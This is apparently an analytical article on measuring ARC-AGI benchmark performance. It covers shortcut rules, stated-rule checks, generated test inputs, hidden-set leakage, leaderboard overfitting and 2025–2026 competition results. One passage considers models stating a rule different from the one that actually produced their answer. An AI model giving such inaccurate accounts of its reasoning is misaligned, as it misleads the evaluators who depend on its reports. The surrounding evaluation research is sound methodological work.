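In their experiments, training on all the test tasks together worked less well than training on each one separately. Retraining the whole network on all 233 puzzles jointly gave 31%, compared with 47% when a fresh copy was trained on each puzzle. A different training setting narrowed the gap to 35% for joint training and 39% for separate training. By contrast, mvakde's transformer, which had no pretraining, lost more than half its score without joint training. A network that has already learned from public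 tasks may have little more to learn from the other test tasks.

A frozen network could still solve a new puzzle from memory. If one of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks had the same rule as the new puzzle, the shared weights might already contain that whole rule, and training the new embedding would only have to find it. In a small exploratory test, Zhao and colleagues erased the embeddings of some puzzles the network had already learned, then trained new embeddings for these and for some new puzzles, keeping the shared weights frozen throughout. The version with a conventional embedding table recovered 100% of the old puzzles but solved only 40.6% of the new ones. Some rules for particular puzzles must therefore have been in the shared weights, since erasing the embeddings did not remove them.

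CHARM's version with 512 numbers per puzzle recovered 87.5% of the old puzzles and solved 75.0% of the new ones. Its smaller gap suggests that its shared weights depend less on particular puzzles and contain more reusable information. The old puzzles came from ARC-AGI-1 and the new ones from ARC-AGI-2, so a difference in difficulty could explain some of the gap in each version, but it would not easily explain why the gap differs between versions.

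## Correct answers produced by the wrong rule

A network's score is the number of grids it gets right, whether it learns from one task or a thousand. It can get a grid right by using a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the tested grids but differs from the one the task's designer intended.

### Why one or two test inputs are not enough

In the invented task, taking the first colour, reading from the top left, works as well as taking the most common one on both demonstrations and the test input. The two rules disagree on this further input, which contains three 7s and two 3s:

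```
Further input    Most common colour    First colour
0 3 0            0 7 0                 0 3 0
7 7 3            7 7 7                 3 3 3
0 7 0            0 7 0                 0 3 0
```

If three cells of one colour and two of another are in random positions, a shortcut that picks the first cell's colour instead of the majority colour would pass one such test 60% of the time, two tests 36% of the time, and ten tests 0.6% of the time. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) note in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* that nearly all of the 800 tasks in the original public sets have a single test input. According to Vahdati and colleagues, the designers of ARC-AGI-2 added subtle distinctions between correct solutions and plausible wrong ones. That should make each test input harder to pass with a shortcut, but most tasks still have only one or two test inputs.

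A rule is "wrong" here if it differs from the one that the designer intended and that most people would infer. A shortcut that fits every demonstration is not a logical error, and Hodel (2024) concedes in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* that the true rule of an ARC task is not well defined. The difference still matters because a solver that uses a shortcut will fail on grids that people would regard as more of the same task.

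### Groups of tasks built on one concept

Moskvichev and colleagues tried to rule out shortcuts by testing each concept many times. Their benchmark, ConceptARC, has ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, and each task has three test inputs. In one task about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects that share a shape. In another, it keeps lines that share an orientation, and in a third it checks whether two halves of a grid match. A shortcut might work on one of these tasks but is unlikely to work on most.

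With three guesses per test input, people averaged about 91% correct across the concepts. The program that won the 2020 competition averaged 51%, and GPT-4 averaged 19%. The winning program searched through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations. It scored 77% on extending shapes to a boundary but 23% on copying, while people scored at least 83% on every concept.

Moskvichev and colleagues found a few ambiguous tasks, and a few where the correct output was a copy of the input, so some shortcuts remained. The method also can't be used on every solver; HRM, for example, had already trained on the ConceptARC tasks. A high average for a concept doesn't show how a solver reached any particular answer.

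### Asking for the rule

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all 480 ConceptARC test inputs. They allowed one answer per input and asked the models to state their rule along with each grid. Their paper, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, was first released as *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*

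The researchers classified the rules by hand as *intended* if they captured the designer's idea, *unintended* if they fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and *incorrect* if they did not fit them. Four annotators independently classified a sample of 192 rules, and any two annotators agreed on 85% of the rules on average. For comparison, the researchers also classified rules that people had written during the 2023 study.

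The table gives the results for text input, with the models allowed to run Python code. The last four columns are shares of the correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
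| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because almost a fifth of people's rules were missing or too vague to classify. If all of those had been unintended or incorrect, the human share would have been 26%, almost the same as o3's. That assumption is extreme, given that 91% of the classifiable human rules were intended.

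Many of the models' shortcuts used the digits that stand for colours. In one task about "above and below", o3 chose which cells to recolour by finding the colour with the larger number. The numbers are arbitrary, but this rule happened to give the right result in both demonstrations. Claude used a different kind of shortcut in a task that required finding the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. It chose the colour that filled the smallest fraction of its bounding box, which would have worked on all three test inputs.

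A single test input favours the intended rule but often fails to detect a shortcut. When o3 stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations, its grid was still correct about 55% of the time, compared with about 96% when it stated the intended rule. When Gemini and Claude stated unintended rules that fitted the demonstrations, their grids were correct 54% and 36% of the time, respectively.

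These figures describe general tendencies rather than fixed strategies. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the test inputs, the overall proportions changed little between runs, but the rule fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of the inputs.

### Text against images

People in the 2023 study saw coloured grids, whereas the models in the table received rows of digits. People therefore had no chance to use the digit shortcuts, and nobody has tested whether they would use them if they could. Beger and colleagues did test the models on images:

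| Model | Correct grid, text | Correct grid, image | Intended rule, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

Accuracy fell sharply when the models saw images instead of text, and o3 without Python produced only 5.6% of the grids correctly. But all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. They often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Annotators judged that perceptual errors affected between 49% and 77% of the answers, depending on the model. Grid accuracy therefore overstated how often the models found the intended rule when they read text, and understated it when they saw images.

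### Does a stated rule describe what the model did?

A model could produce a grid by one method and describe another, so Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the grid given with it. With text input, the rule and grid matched in 98% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's. The researchers conclude that the stated rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning.

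The check can't separate two rules that give the same grid. Suppose a model solves the invented task by taking the first colour, then reports that it took the most common one. Its grid of 7s fits that report, so the annotators would record an intended rule that matched the answer. The true share of shortcuts among correct grids could therefore be higher than the table suggests, or lower if a model used the intended rule but described it poorly.

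Wrong grids are better evidence than correct ones that a model used the rule it stated. If the rule is odd and the model produces exactly the wrong grid that the rule implies, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. With text input, just over half of o3's wrong grids came with an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations, so its shortcuts seem to have guided its answers. Even so, the rule and the grid may both result from earlier reasoning that the rule doesn't fully describe.

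### Fresh inputs for the same rule

A researcher can test a solver on more inputs instead of interpreting the rule it states. For each public training task of ARC-AGI-1, Hodel's RE-ARC contains a generator, which makes new pairs of grids, and a verifier, which calculates the correct output for a given input. Researchers can discard pairs on which the two programs disagree. Each generator can produce at least 10,000 different examples.

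It is hard to decide how much the new inputs should differ from the old ones. A generator for the invented task could reasonably vary the grid size and the number of colours, and it would have to avoid ties. But the demonstrations do not show what to do if the background is a colour other than 0, so a solver that failed on such a grid might still have understood the task.

Hodel designed RE-ARC for breadth, removing any limit that a task's rule did not seem to require. In *ARC-GEN*, Moffitt (2025) instead wrote generators that closely imitate the original examples of the same 400 tasks. Moffitt compared the two collections using existing reference programs for 27% of the tasks. The programs had a success rate of 100% on ARC-GEN's examples but only 3.7% on RE-ARC's. A solver can therefore fail on RE-ARC without having used a shortcut, because RE-ARC's examples can go beyond what the original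 demonstrations reveal.

In 2025, Google ran a contest to write the shortest program for each ARC task, and the organisers expected some entrants to store the known answers in their code. Moffitt used ARC-GEN to generate hundreds of new examples per task, about 100,000 in all, to exclude such programs.

Zhao and colleagues released their programs for the ARC-AGI-2 training tasks in September 2026 under the name Re-ARC2. RE-ARC already covered 391 of the 1,000 tasks, and a coding agent wrote generators and verifiers for the other 609. Each verifier had to reproduce every official pair, and human reviewers inspected samples of the new grids. They found 19 tasks whose programs needed correction, but the rule itself was wrong in only two. A second AI model then flagged 22 tasks. Seven of these had real faults in the new programs, and nine had errors in the official examples. It flagged a larger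 share of RE-ARC's tasks, 6.75% compared with 3.6%.

Zhao and colleagues built Re-ARC2 as training data, and nobody appears to have used it yet to test for shortcuts. Both collections cover only public training tasks, so neither can show how many correct answers on the evaluation sets came from shortcuts.

### Ten test inputs instead of one

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used generated inputs as a test. They created 1,600 new tasks, 100 for each ConceptARC concept, with three demonstrations and ten test inputs per task. They reviewed every task by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

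The best of the eight language models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63.5% of the test inputs correctly. It solved at least one input on 93.2% of the tasks, but all ten on only 23.2%. With one test input per task, it would have scored about 63%, nearly three times the share of tasks on which it solved all ten.

Shortcuts account for only part of the missing 40 points. A model that had the right rule but slipped on one grid in twenty would get all ten right only 60% of the time. Faulty tasks probably explain little of the gap, because at least one model solved all ten inputs on 68.9% of the tasks. Separating slips from shortcuts would require checking whether the wrong grids follow a consistent rule.

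Mondorf and colleagues also trained VARC and TRM from scratch on the three demonstrations of every task. Each network received the correct task identifier and ten new inputs, which is close to the test that earlier experiments on task identifiers lacked. VARC answered 17.6% of the inputs correctly and solved all ten on 2% of the tasks. TRM answered 7.4% correctly and solved all ten on 0.1% of the tasks. These figures are weak evidence about TRM's 40% on ARC-AGI-1, because the researchers left out augmentation and voting, which that score depends on heavily.

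Retrained with 24 examples per task instead of three, VARC correctly answered 77.4% of the same test inputs and solved all ten on 58.3% of the tasks, more than any of the language models. The network could evidently represent many of these rules. With three examples, it had probably learned partial rules or shortcuts that the extra examples ruled out.

### Running a program on new inputs

An explicit program is better evidence of a solver's rule than a verbal description because a researcher can run it on new grids and see what it outputs, without having to interpret it. If the solver produces its answers by running the program, the stated rule is also the one that produced the grid.

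In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 to write such programs for each of the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Each program had to work on the task's original pairs, about 250 ARC-GEN examples and 50 further new ones.

The models also took four other tests of the same rule. They had to judge whether five pairs of grids followed it, create a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Each test took place in a separate conversation.

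The GPT, Gemini and Claude models produced the correct grid on 84–89% of the tasks. Models passed all five additional tests on between 21% (MiniMax) and 58% (Gemini) of the tasks. Kimi produced fewer correct grids than MiniMax (63% compared with 73%) but passed all five tests almost twice as often. The researchers also wrote 50 new tasks, and no model passed all five tests on more than 8% of them.

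Part of the drop is expected by chance, because a model that independently passed each test 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time. To account for this, the researchers took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and tested it five more times, using either five different tests or one test repeated. At least one failure occurred in 25.5% of trials with different tests and 20.2% with a repeated test. Using different tests therefore exposes more failures than repeating one, but the difference is much smaller than the headline drop suggests.

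On the same 20 tasks, each of GPT-5.4's programs passed its first 50 new examples, and testing with up to 10,000 more never changed the result. When the model answered directly, it failed at least one of ten new versions of the test on 15 of the 20 tasks. GPT-5.4 could evidently write a rule that worked generally and still fail to follow it when answering directly.

Beger and colleagues describe such failures as models contradicting their own rule. When a model's program was correct on the original pairs but its answer to another test was wrong, the program's output matched that answer only 21% of the time on the public tasks. Most of the errors therefore did not come from applying a slightly faulty program. But a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer, so the 21% figure alone is not evidence of a special kind of inconsistency. The model also could not see its program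 during the other tests and may have inferred the rule again each time.

A correct program is strong evidence that a model can find the rule, but it does not prove that the model used that rule when it predicted a grid directly.

### Changing the task

Altering a task can expose a shortcut if the right answer and the shortcut's answer change in different ways. In the invented task, recolouring would not expose the shortcut, because if every 7 becomes an 8, the majority rule and the first-colour rule both produce 8s. Turning the whole task upside down might not expose it either, because a solver could switch to a last-colour rule, which fits all the rotated grids.

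Turning only the test input upside down exposes the shortcut. The first coloured cell is then a 3, while most of the shape is still 7. This works because the majority rule doesn't depend on the grid's orientation. If the rule were "move every shape to the bottom edge", the correct answer would no longer be a rotated copy of the old one. Hodel gives a similar reason for not relying on fixed augmentations, which can break a task's examples.

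The digit shortcuts need a different alteration. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "@" and tested GPT-5.2 on both public evaluation sets, with two runs for each version:

| Benchmark | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

The rules were unchanged, so a solver that treated the digits as arbitrary labels should have scored about the same. The researchers suggest that the model has overfitted to the digits and may use numerical shortcuts. The experiment can't separate those shortcuts from familiarity with ARC's usual colour code, and symbols may also be harder for the model to process. The model kept more than four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so most of its success there did not depend on the digits.

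An unchanged score is weaker evidence when a model has trained on the same kind of alteration. HRM or TRM, for example, could learn the first-colour shortcut for the upright version of the invented task and the last-colour shortcut for the upside-down version, with a separate embedding for each. On the further input above, the predictions for both versions would count as votes for the same wrong grid. CompressARC's consistency is weak evidence too, because it comes from the network's design. A better test uses an alteration that the model was neither trained nor designed to handle.

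Researchers can also change one element of the rule and check whether a model detects the change. In PotARCin's judging test, some of the faulty pairs came from verifiers with a step removed or altered, and others contained human mistakes. On the public tasks, the models wrongly accepted 2–27% of the pairs from altered verifiers and 8–31% of those with human mistakes. On the 50 new tasks, they accepted up to 23% of the pairs from altered verifiers but 47–71% of those with human mistakes.

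People's mistakes often come from a sensible but incorrect reading of the rule, so they are useful for testing whether a model has the intended rule. But several rules can fit ARC's demonstrations. A pair that the benchmark counts as faulty may follow one of the other rules, so a model that accepts it has not necessarily reasoned badly.

### Looking for the rule inside the network

Mondorf and colleagues also examined how models represent tasks internally. They recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal state just after the model had read the third demonstration, then checked whether tasks that required the same action, such as moving or recolouring objects, had more similar states than tasks that required different actions. At the layer where the pattern was strongest, this was true in 73.4% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. Grouping the tasks by ConceptARC concept instead gave 64.5%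 at the same layer.

Similar-looking grids explained only part of this. When the researchers compared only tasks that looked alike, the figure for actions was still 71.6%, compared with 60% from visual features alone. The figure for VARC's task embeddings was even higher, at 86.2%.

The models therefore seem to represent what kind of change a task requires, even across grids that look different. This is some evidence of abstraction, but it does not show whether a model uses the intended rule or a shortcut. In the invented task, the majority rule and the first-colour rule both recolour the whole shape, so a model using either could represent the task as "recolouring". VARC's embeddings grouped actions well even though the network, trained on three examples per task, solved all ten test inputs on only 2% of tasks.

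Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation and have not shown that the models use these representations to answer. To test this, they propose shifting a task's representation towards a different action and checking whether the output grid changes to match.

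## What a score on a hidden test set can show

Researchers can look for shortcuts only in tasks that they can read and alter. ARC's official scores come from hidden tasks, and outsiders usually learn only the percentage that a system solved. Hiding the tasks makes it unlikely that a high score came from having the correct grids in the training data, because a developer can't train on answers that only the organisers have seen. The score is much weaker evidence of how the system got from the demonstrations to its answers.

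### Hidden tasks still come with demonstrations

If the majority-colour task were part of a hidden set and ARC Prize ran HRM on it, HRM would train on the two demonstration pairs before answering the test input, as it did for the public tasks. It would learn a rule for this one task even though nothing had leaked from the hidden set.

Training under the transductive protocol includes the hidden tasks' demonstrations, so a system that stores one program per task can pass a hidden test. Keeping the test outputs secret doesn't prevent this, because the system can fit each program without them.

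ARC Prize obtained HRM's score of 32% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 from such a run. The 32% therefore measures HRM's training procedure, since the network that scored 41% on the public tasks was never tested on the hidden set.

Other systems build a program for each hidden task more explicitly. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system from the company Poetiq that has a language model write code for each task, then runs the code, checks it and fixes the errors. Chollet and colleagues verified a version built on Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2 at $31 per task, compared with 31% at $0.81 per task for Gemini 3 Pro alone.

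Cole and Osman measured how much a private-set score can depend on what a system does after it receives the task. On ARC-AGI-1, voting over augmented versions of each task multiplied their model's accuracy by 2.6, and training on the task's demonstrations multiplied it by a further 3, so the two methods together raised it almost eightfold. At that rate, a system that solved 39% of the private tasks with both methods would have solved about 5% with neither.

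| How a system might get a task right | Possible on a hidden task? |
|---|---|
| Recalling the test output from its training data | Only if the task has leaked |
| Recalling a rule that it learned from another task | Yes, if the two tasks share a rule |
| Fitting a program to this task's demonstrations | Yes |
| Using a shortcut that happens to suit the test input | Yes |
| Inferring the rule by a method that works across tasks | Yes |

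Keeping a test set hidden makes it harder to check whether a system was trained on tasks that share a rule with the test tasks. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a competition system with about 200 million parameters whose developers generated more than 2.3 million synthetic tasks for training. Some of those tasks may share a rule with a hidden one. Anyone with the generated data could search it for a match to a public task, but only the organisers could search for a match to a hidden one.

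### HRM's nine-point gap

HRM scored 41% on 400 public tasks and 32% on 100 semi-private ones. Each figure is an estimate of the share that HRM would solve in a much larger pool of similar tasks, and it depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the set. The *standard error* measures how much a figure typically varies for that reason. For the difference between the two scores, it is:

```
SE = √( 0.41 × 0.59 / 400  +  0.32 × 0.68 / 100 )  ≈  0.053
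```

The nine-point gap is thus about 1.7 standard errors. If HRM were equally good at both kinds of task, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5% before they call a difference significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about one point to a drop of about 19.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the small size of the hidden set, so testing HRM on more public tasks would hardly reduce it. If HRM's true drop were ten points, a comparison of this size would detect it at the usual significance threshold slightly less than half the time.

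Chance is only one possible cause of HRM's nine-point drop. The two ARC-AGI-1 sets may also differ in difficulty, since the organisers never matched them. ARC Prize expected a small drop for that reason, though it called nine points "on the high side of normal variation". Akyürek and colleagues' test-time training provides a rough comparison. It scored 47.5% on the semi-private set, against 53.0% on the public tasks for their best single model and 61.9% when they added a system that writes programs. The gap was therefore either 5.5 or 14.4 points, depending on which version ARC Prize ran, so HRM's is not unusual. But developers can tune any system to the public tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate difficulty either.

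The smaller size of the semi-private set may also have lowered HRM's score by a few points. In the public run, HRM trained on the demonstrations of all 400 evaluation tasks together, and similar networks have benefited from such joint training. The semi-private set has only 100 tasks, so HRM would have had fewer to train on, unless ARC Prize kept the public evaluation tasks in the training data.

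Gaps between scores on ARC-AGI-2's evaluation sets are easier to interpret because the organisers used human trials to match the sets. HRM's 2% on the semi-private set is only two or three tasks out of 120, too few to make it a useful example. McGovern's version of TRM solved 10% of the public evaluation tasks (12 tasks) and 6.67% in the competition (eight tasks), a difference of less than one standard error.

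Matching two test sets by how hard people find them does not ensure that they are equally hard for a neural network, which can do poorly on large grids or operations like counting that give people no trouble.

### Would overfitting have caused a collapse?

*Overfitting* means learning details of particular data that don't hold for new data. ARC Prize argued that if HRM had overfitted to the public set, its semi-private score could have fallen to about 10% or less. HRM solved 32 of 100 tasks, which a system with a true success rate of 10% would almost never do, so its score did not fall that far. But ARC Prize did not explain how it got the 10% figure, and less extreme overfitting would produce a smaller drop.

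Suppose HRM could really solve 32% of the tasks in each set, and its training data had contained the answers to one in eight of the public tasks it couldn't solve. Its public score would have been about 40%, almost exactly what its developers reported. There is no sign of such a leak, because the developers withheld the test outputs from the training data. The example shows only that a leak could produce a nine-point drop.

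A more likely form of overfitting is in the system's design. HRM's developers could see how each design choice, such as the number of augmented versions or the length of training, affected the public score. Choices made this way tend to suit the public tasks slightly better than other tasks. That would cause a modest drop in score on the hidden set, but so would harder hidden tasks.

Fitting one program per task would cause no drop on the hidden set, because the system fits a new program to every hidden task as well. This explains how ARC Prize could attribute most of HRM's score to learning the specific tasks it was about to answer and, in the same analysis, take the hidden result as a sign that HRM had not overfitted. ARC Prize also suspected that HRM's approach would not generalise, because the program it learns stays implicit in the network. The semi-private run could not test that suspicion,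 because each task required only one or two new outputs.

### How a set of tasks loses its value

The public evaluation set loses its value fastest because developers can train on it. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes preparing a competition entry by collecting Python programs that solve the public training tasks. Trelis planned to add programs for the public evaluation tasks later, to "try and juice our model", which would mean "losing the ability to run an independent evaluation". This is reasonable for a competitor who cares only about the hidden score, but the model's score on the public evaluation set would then be a score on its training data.

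Developers can overfit to a test set without training on it, by submitting many versions of a system and keeping the one that scores best. If a system would solve 20% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks in the long run, its score on a set of 120 will typically vary by about 3.7 points in either direction. If a team submits ten equally good versions whose successes are unrelated, the best will score about 26% on average, and the best of a hundred will score about 29%. Real versions of one system mostly solve the same tasks, so the true effect is smaller, but selecting the best score always biases the result upwards.

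In 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues, 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries on Kaggle, the website that hosts the competition, or about ten per team. When McGovern resubmitted the same pretrained model with minor alterations, it sometimes got half the original score.

A competitor could also use scores to learn about the hidden tasks. An entry is a program that runs on those tasks, so a competitor could write one that answers only when the test input contains, say, exactly three colours. Any score above zero would show that such tasks exist and that the entry can solve some of them. A single submission reveals very little this way, though a competitor could learn more from thousands.

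The competition guards against this by using two hidden sets. Under the 2026 rules, ARC Prize showed scores on the semi-private set during the contest and used the private set to choose the winners. Teams could tune their entries to the semi-private set, but the final ranking came from tasks on which they had received no feedback.

Reusing a private test set for several years makes its scores weaker evidence of general reasoning. The competitions from 2020 to 2024 all used ARC-AGI-1. Researchers build on whatever scored well the year before, so the field gradually selects methods that suit those particular tasks, even if no team ever sees them. This effect is hard to separate from real progress. ARC-AGI-2 has been used in only two contests, and ARC Prize made the 2026 contest the last to use it.

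A test set also stops being informative once the best systems solve nearly all of it. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of model scores, lists ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the same ARC-AGI-1 score, 98.5%, so the set can no longer rank them. On 100 tasks, that score is one and a half tasks short of full marks. The same one or two tasks may be too hard for all ten models, or may contain mistakes.

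### Sending hidden tasks to outside companies

ARC Prize checks systems it can run itself differently from systems that only their makers can run. It verifies an independent system such as HRM only if the developers have published the code and the run costs less than $10,000 and finishes within 12 hours. ARC Prize accepted HRM's ARC-AGI-2 run even though it took 12 hours and 35 minutes, because about 50 minutes of that was spent on optional checkpoints.

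ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* also leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run. ARC Prize counts missing answers as wrong and labels results "preview" when they are unofficial and may rest on incomplete testing.

ARC Prize leaves out the correct outputs when it sends tasks to the provider of a commercial model, but this protects the set less as models improve. A company that keeps the prompts and replies has the demonstrations, the test inputs and the model's answers. If the model scores 90%, about 90% of those answers are the correct grids. Training a later model on these records would expose it to correct answers for most of the set, even if nobody at the company knew which answers were right.

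In June 2026, this risk led ARC Prize to decline to run its verified evaluations on Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Anthropic had released the model on the condition that it would retain all users' prompts and outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. The article calls these tasks the "private test set", but ARC Prize calls the set it sends to model providers semi-private.

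Retaining the tasks for thirty days is not the same as training on them, and nothing suggests that Anthropic intended to do so, but ARC Prize couldn't check. A leak would also be hard to detect afterwards. The obvious method is to compare a model's scores on the semi-private and private sets, but ARC Prize can't run a commercial model on the private set without exposing that set in the same way.

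ARC Prize later published scores for Fable 5. Its results table lists the model at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score for ARC-AGI-3. These are probably semi-private scores, because the table also gives 90.4% for a later Anthropic model, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) labels that figure "ARC-AGI-2 Semi-Private". The table does not give the date of the Fable 5 test or the terms on which Anthropic handled the tasks. ARC Prize may have obtained an exemption from the retention rule or decided to accept the risk.

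### The 2025 competition

The label "public leaderboard" on published scores from the 2025 competition is confusing. Kaggle uses it for the ranking that everyone can see during a contest, but that year's scores on it came from the semi-private tasks, not the public evaluation set. The final ranking used the private set.

NVIDIA, whose team built NVARC, described the system's winning 24.03% as a public leaderboard score, but ARC Prize lists the same figure as a private score. A system is unlikely to get exactly the same score on two different sets of tasks, so NVIDIA probably mislabelled the private result. Anyone who took the two figures for separate results would conclude that NVARC did as well on the final test as on the public leaderboard.

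| Entry | Score | Set |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, final | 24.03% | Private |
| The ARChitects, 11 August | 16.94% | Semi-private |
| The ARChitects, final | 16.53% | Private |
| MindsAI, final | 12.64% | Private |

The ARChitects' two scores come from different models, so the small difference between them is not evidence of a small gap between leaderboard and private performance. The August leaderboard score of 16.94% came from a language model that predicted each grid one piece at a time. The team decided this would not be enough to win and switched to a *masked diffusion* model, which fills in hidden cells over several rounds and scored 16.53% on the private tasks. They probably chose the new model because it did better on the leaderboard. If so, it must have scored above 16.94% there and then dropped on the private tasks, as one would expect when an entry is chosen by its leaderboard score.

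The same mix of sets complicates a 2026 comparison. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a solver with no neural network. For each task, it searches for the programs that best compress the grids, guided by hand-written detectors for core-knowledge concepts. It scored 13.33% (16 tasks) on the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task.

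Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC's system and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. That is 7.5 points above NVARC's own 24.03%, but the combined system was scored on the semi-private set and NVARC on the private set. Between two separate samples of 120 tasks, a difference of that size is only about 1.3 standard errors. Running NVARC with and without AlexNot on the same tasks would show much more clearly whether AlexNot helps.

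### The 2026 competition

ARC Prize released the 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. Tufa Labs came second, and four teams passed ARC Prize's goal of 85%. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) also reports that the score came from hidden tasks and the system ran offline.

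A score of 91.25% equals 109.5 of the 120 tasks, and the half probably comes from partial credit for a task with more than one test input. The standard error is about 2.6 points, so the system would probably solve between 85% and 95% of a larger pool of similar tasks. The rise from 24.03% is too large to be mostly chance, and an easier set can't explain most of it because both contests used the private set of ARC-AGI-2 for their final scores.

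A competition score on ARC Prize's private tasks is about the best evidence a hidden test can give against stored answers. ARC Prize does not send these tasks to model providers, and the entries had no internet access while they ran. They also had limited computing power. ARC Prize describes competition systems as working within a budget of $50 for 120 tasks. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* describes a system designed for a limit of four L4 graphics processors and 12 hours for 240 tasks, an average of three minutes per task.

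A score this high also limits how much the system could have relied on shortcuts. On ConceptARC, o3 produced the correct grid about 55% of the time when the rule it gave fitted the demonstrations but was not the intended one. If shortcuts succeeded equally often on ARC-AGI-2, a system that used them on more than about a fifth of the tasks could not have reached 91%, even if it solved every other task. This limit is rough, since the contest allows two attempts and some shortcuts succeed more often than others. The same calculation sets no useful limit for NVARC's 24%, because a system could reach that score with shortcuts alone.

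Much less is known about how the winning systems found their rules. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but does not say what Chen or the other three teams used, or whether they trained on synthetic tasks. Chollet and colleagues say the top three entries of 2025 continued progress in test-time training and in combining several models or predictions, and NVARC relied heavily on synthetic data. The 2026 teams may well have started from those published systems, as Case and Danger did, but the rise from 24% to 91% in one year could also have come from a different method.

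Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. A model can therefore beat the 2025 winner's score without pretraining on text from the internet, although the two scores come from different hidden sets. The score does not show how much of the model's performance came from synthetic tasks and how much from the hidden tasks' own demonstrations.

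Because the winning solutions are open source, researchers can measure what each part contributes by turning off test-time training, removing the synthetic data, or resetting the system before each task so that it can't use one hidden task to help solve another. Anyone could run these tests on the public evaluation set. ARC Prize could repeat them on the private set, where a drop in the score could not be due to the loss of memorised answers.

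Nobody outside the companies can run the same experiments on the commercial models, which have the highest scores. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has the highest ARC-AGI-2 score in ARC Prize's table, at 95.8%. This is 4.6 points, or about 1.4 standard errors, above Chen's result. The score comes from the test set that ARC Prize sends to outside providers.

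## Familiarity with the test in large pretrained models

Unless some of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks leaked, OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 without them, so the model's 95.8% score is unlikely to come from memorised answers. But a large language model's training data can include the public ARC tasks, papers and code about them, and huge numbers of artificial tasks in the same style. If the hidden tasks are similar enough to this material, it may have helped GPT-6.2 solve them.

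### How practice can cover a hidden test

Two sets of tasks are *identically distributed* if the same process produced both. This makes scores on the two sets comparable, but it also makes the public tasks a good guide to the hidden ones. Suppose that ARC tasks used *N* equally common rules, and that a developer trained a model on *M* tasks whose rules came at random from the same pool. The share of hidden tasks whose rule also occurred in training would be:

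```
coverage = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^M  ≈  1 − e^(−M/N)
```

If there were a million equally common rules, 1,000 public tasks would cover about 0.1% of the hidden tasks. A million generated tasks would cover 63%, and three million would cover 95%, without copying a hidden task. Real rules are not equally common, nobody knows how many there are, and a generator will miss some that a human designer would think of. But practising a similar rule also helps. A model that had practised "paint every shape in its rarest colour" would have little left to work out in the invented majority-colour task.

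*ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to produce practice on this scale:

1. A model writes new tasks in the style of the benchmark.
2. It solves them, and a reliable checker confirms which solutions are right.
3. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that it produced.
4. The cycle repeats, for up to millions of tasks.

ARC tasks suit this method because a computer can check a solution exactly. The paper argues that such dense practice could greatly reduce or even remove the need to adapt to anything new during the test. That is possible, but training on successful reasoning could also teach a model better ways to look for a rule, which would help with tasks unlike any it had practised. An ARC score doesn't show which of the two produced it.

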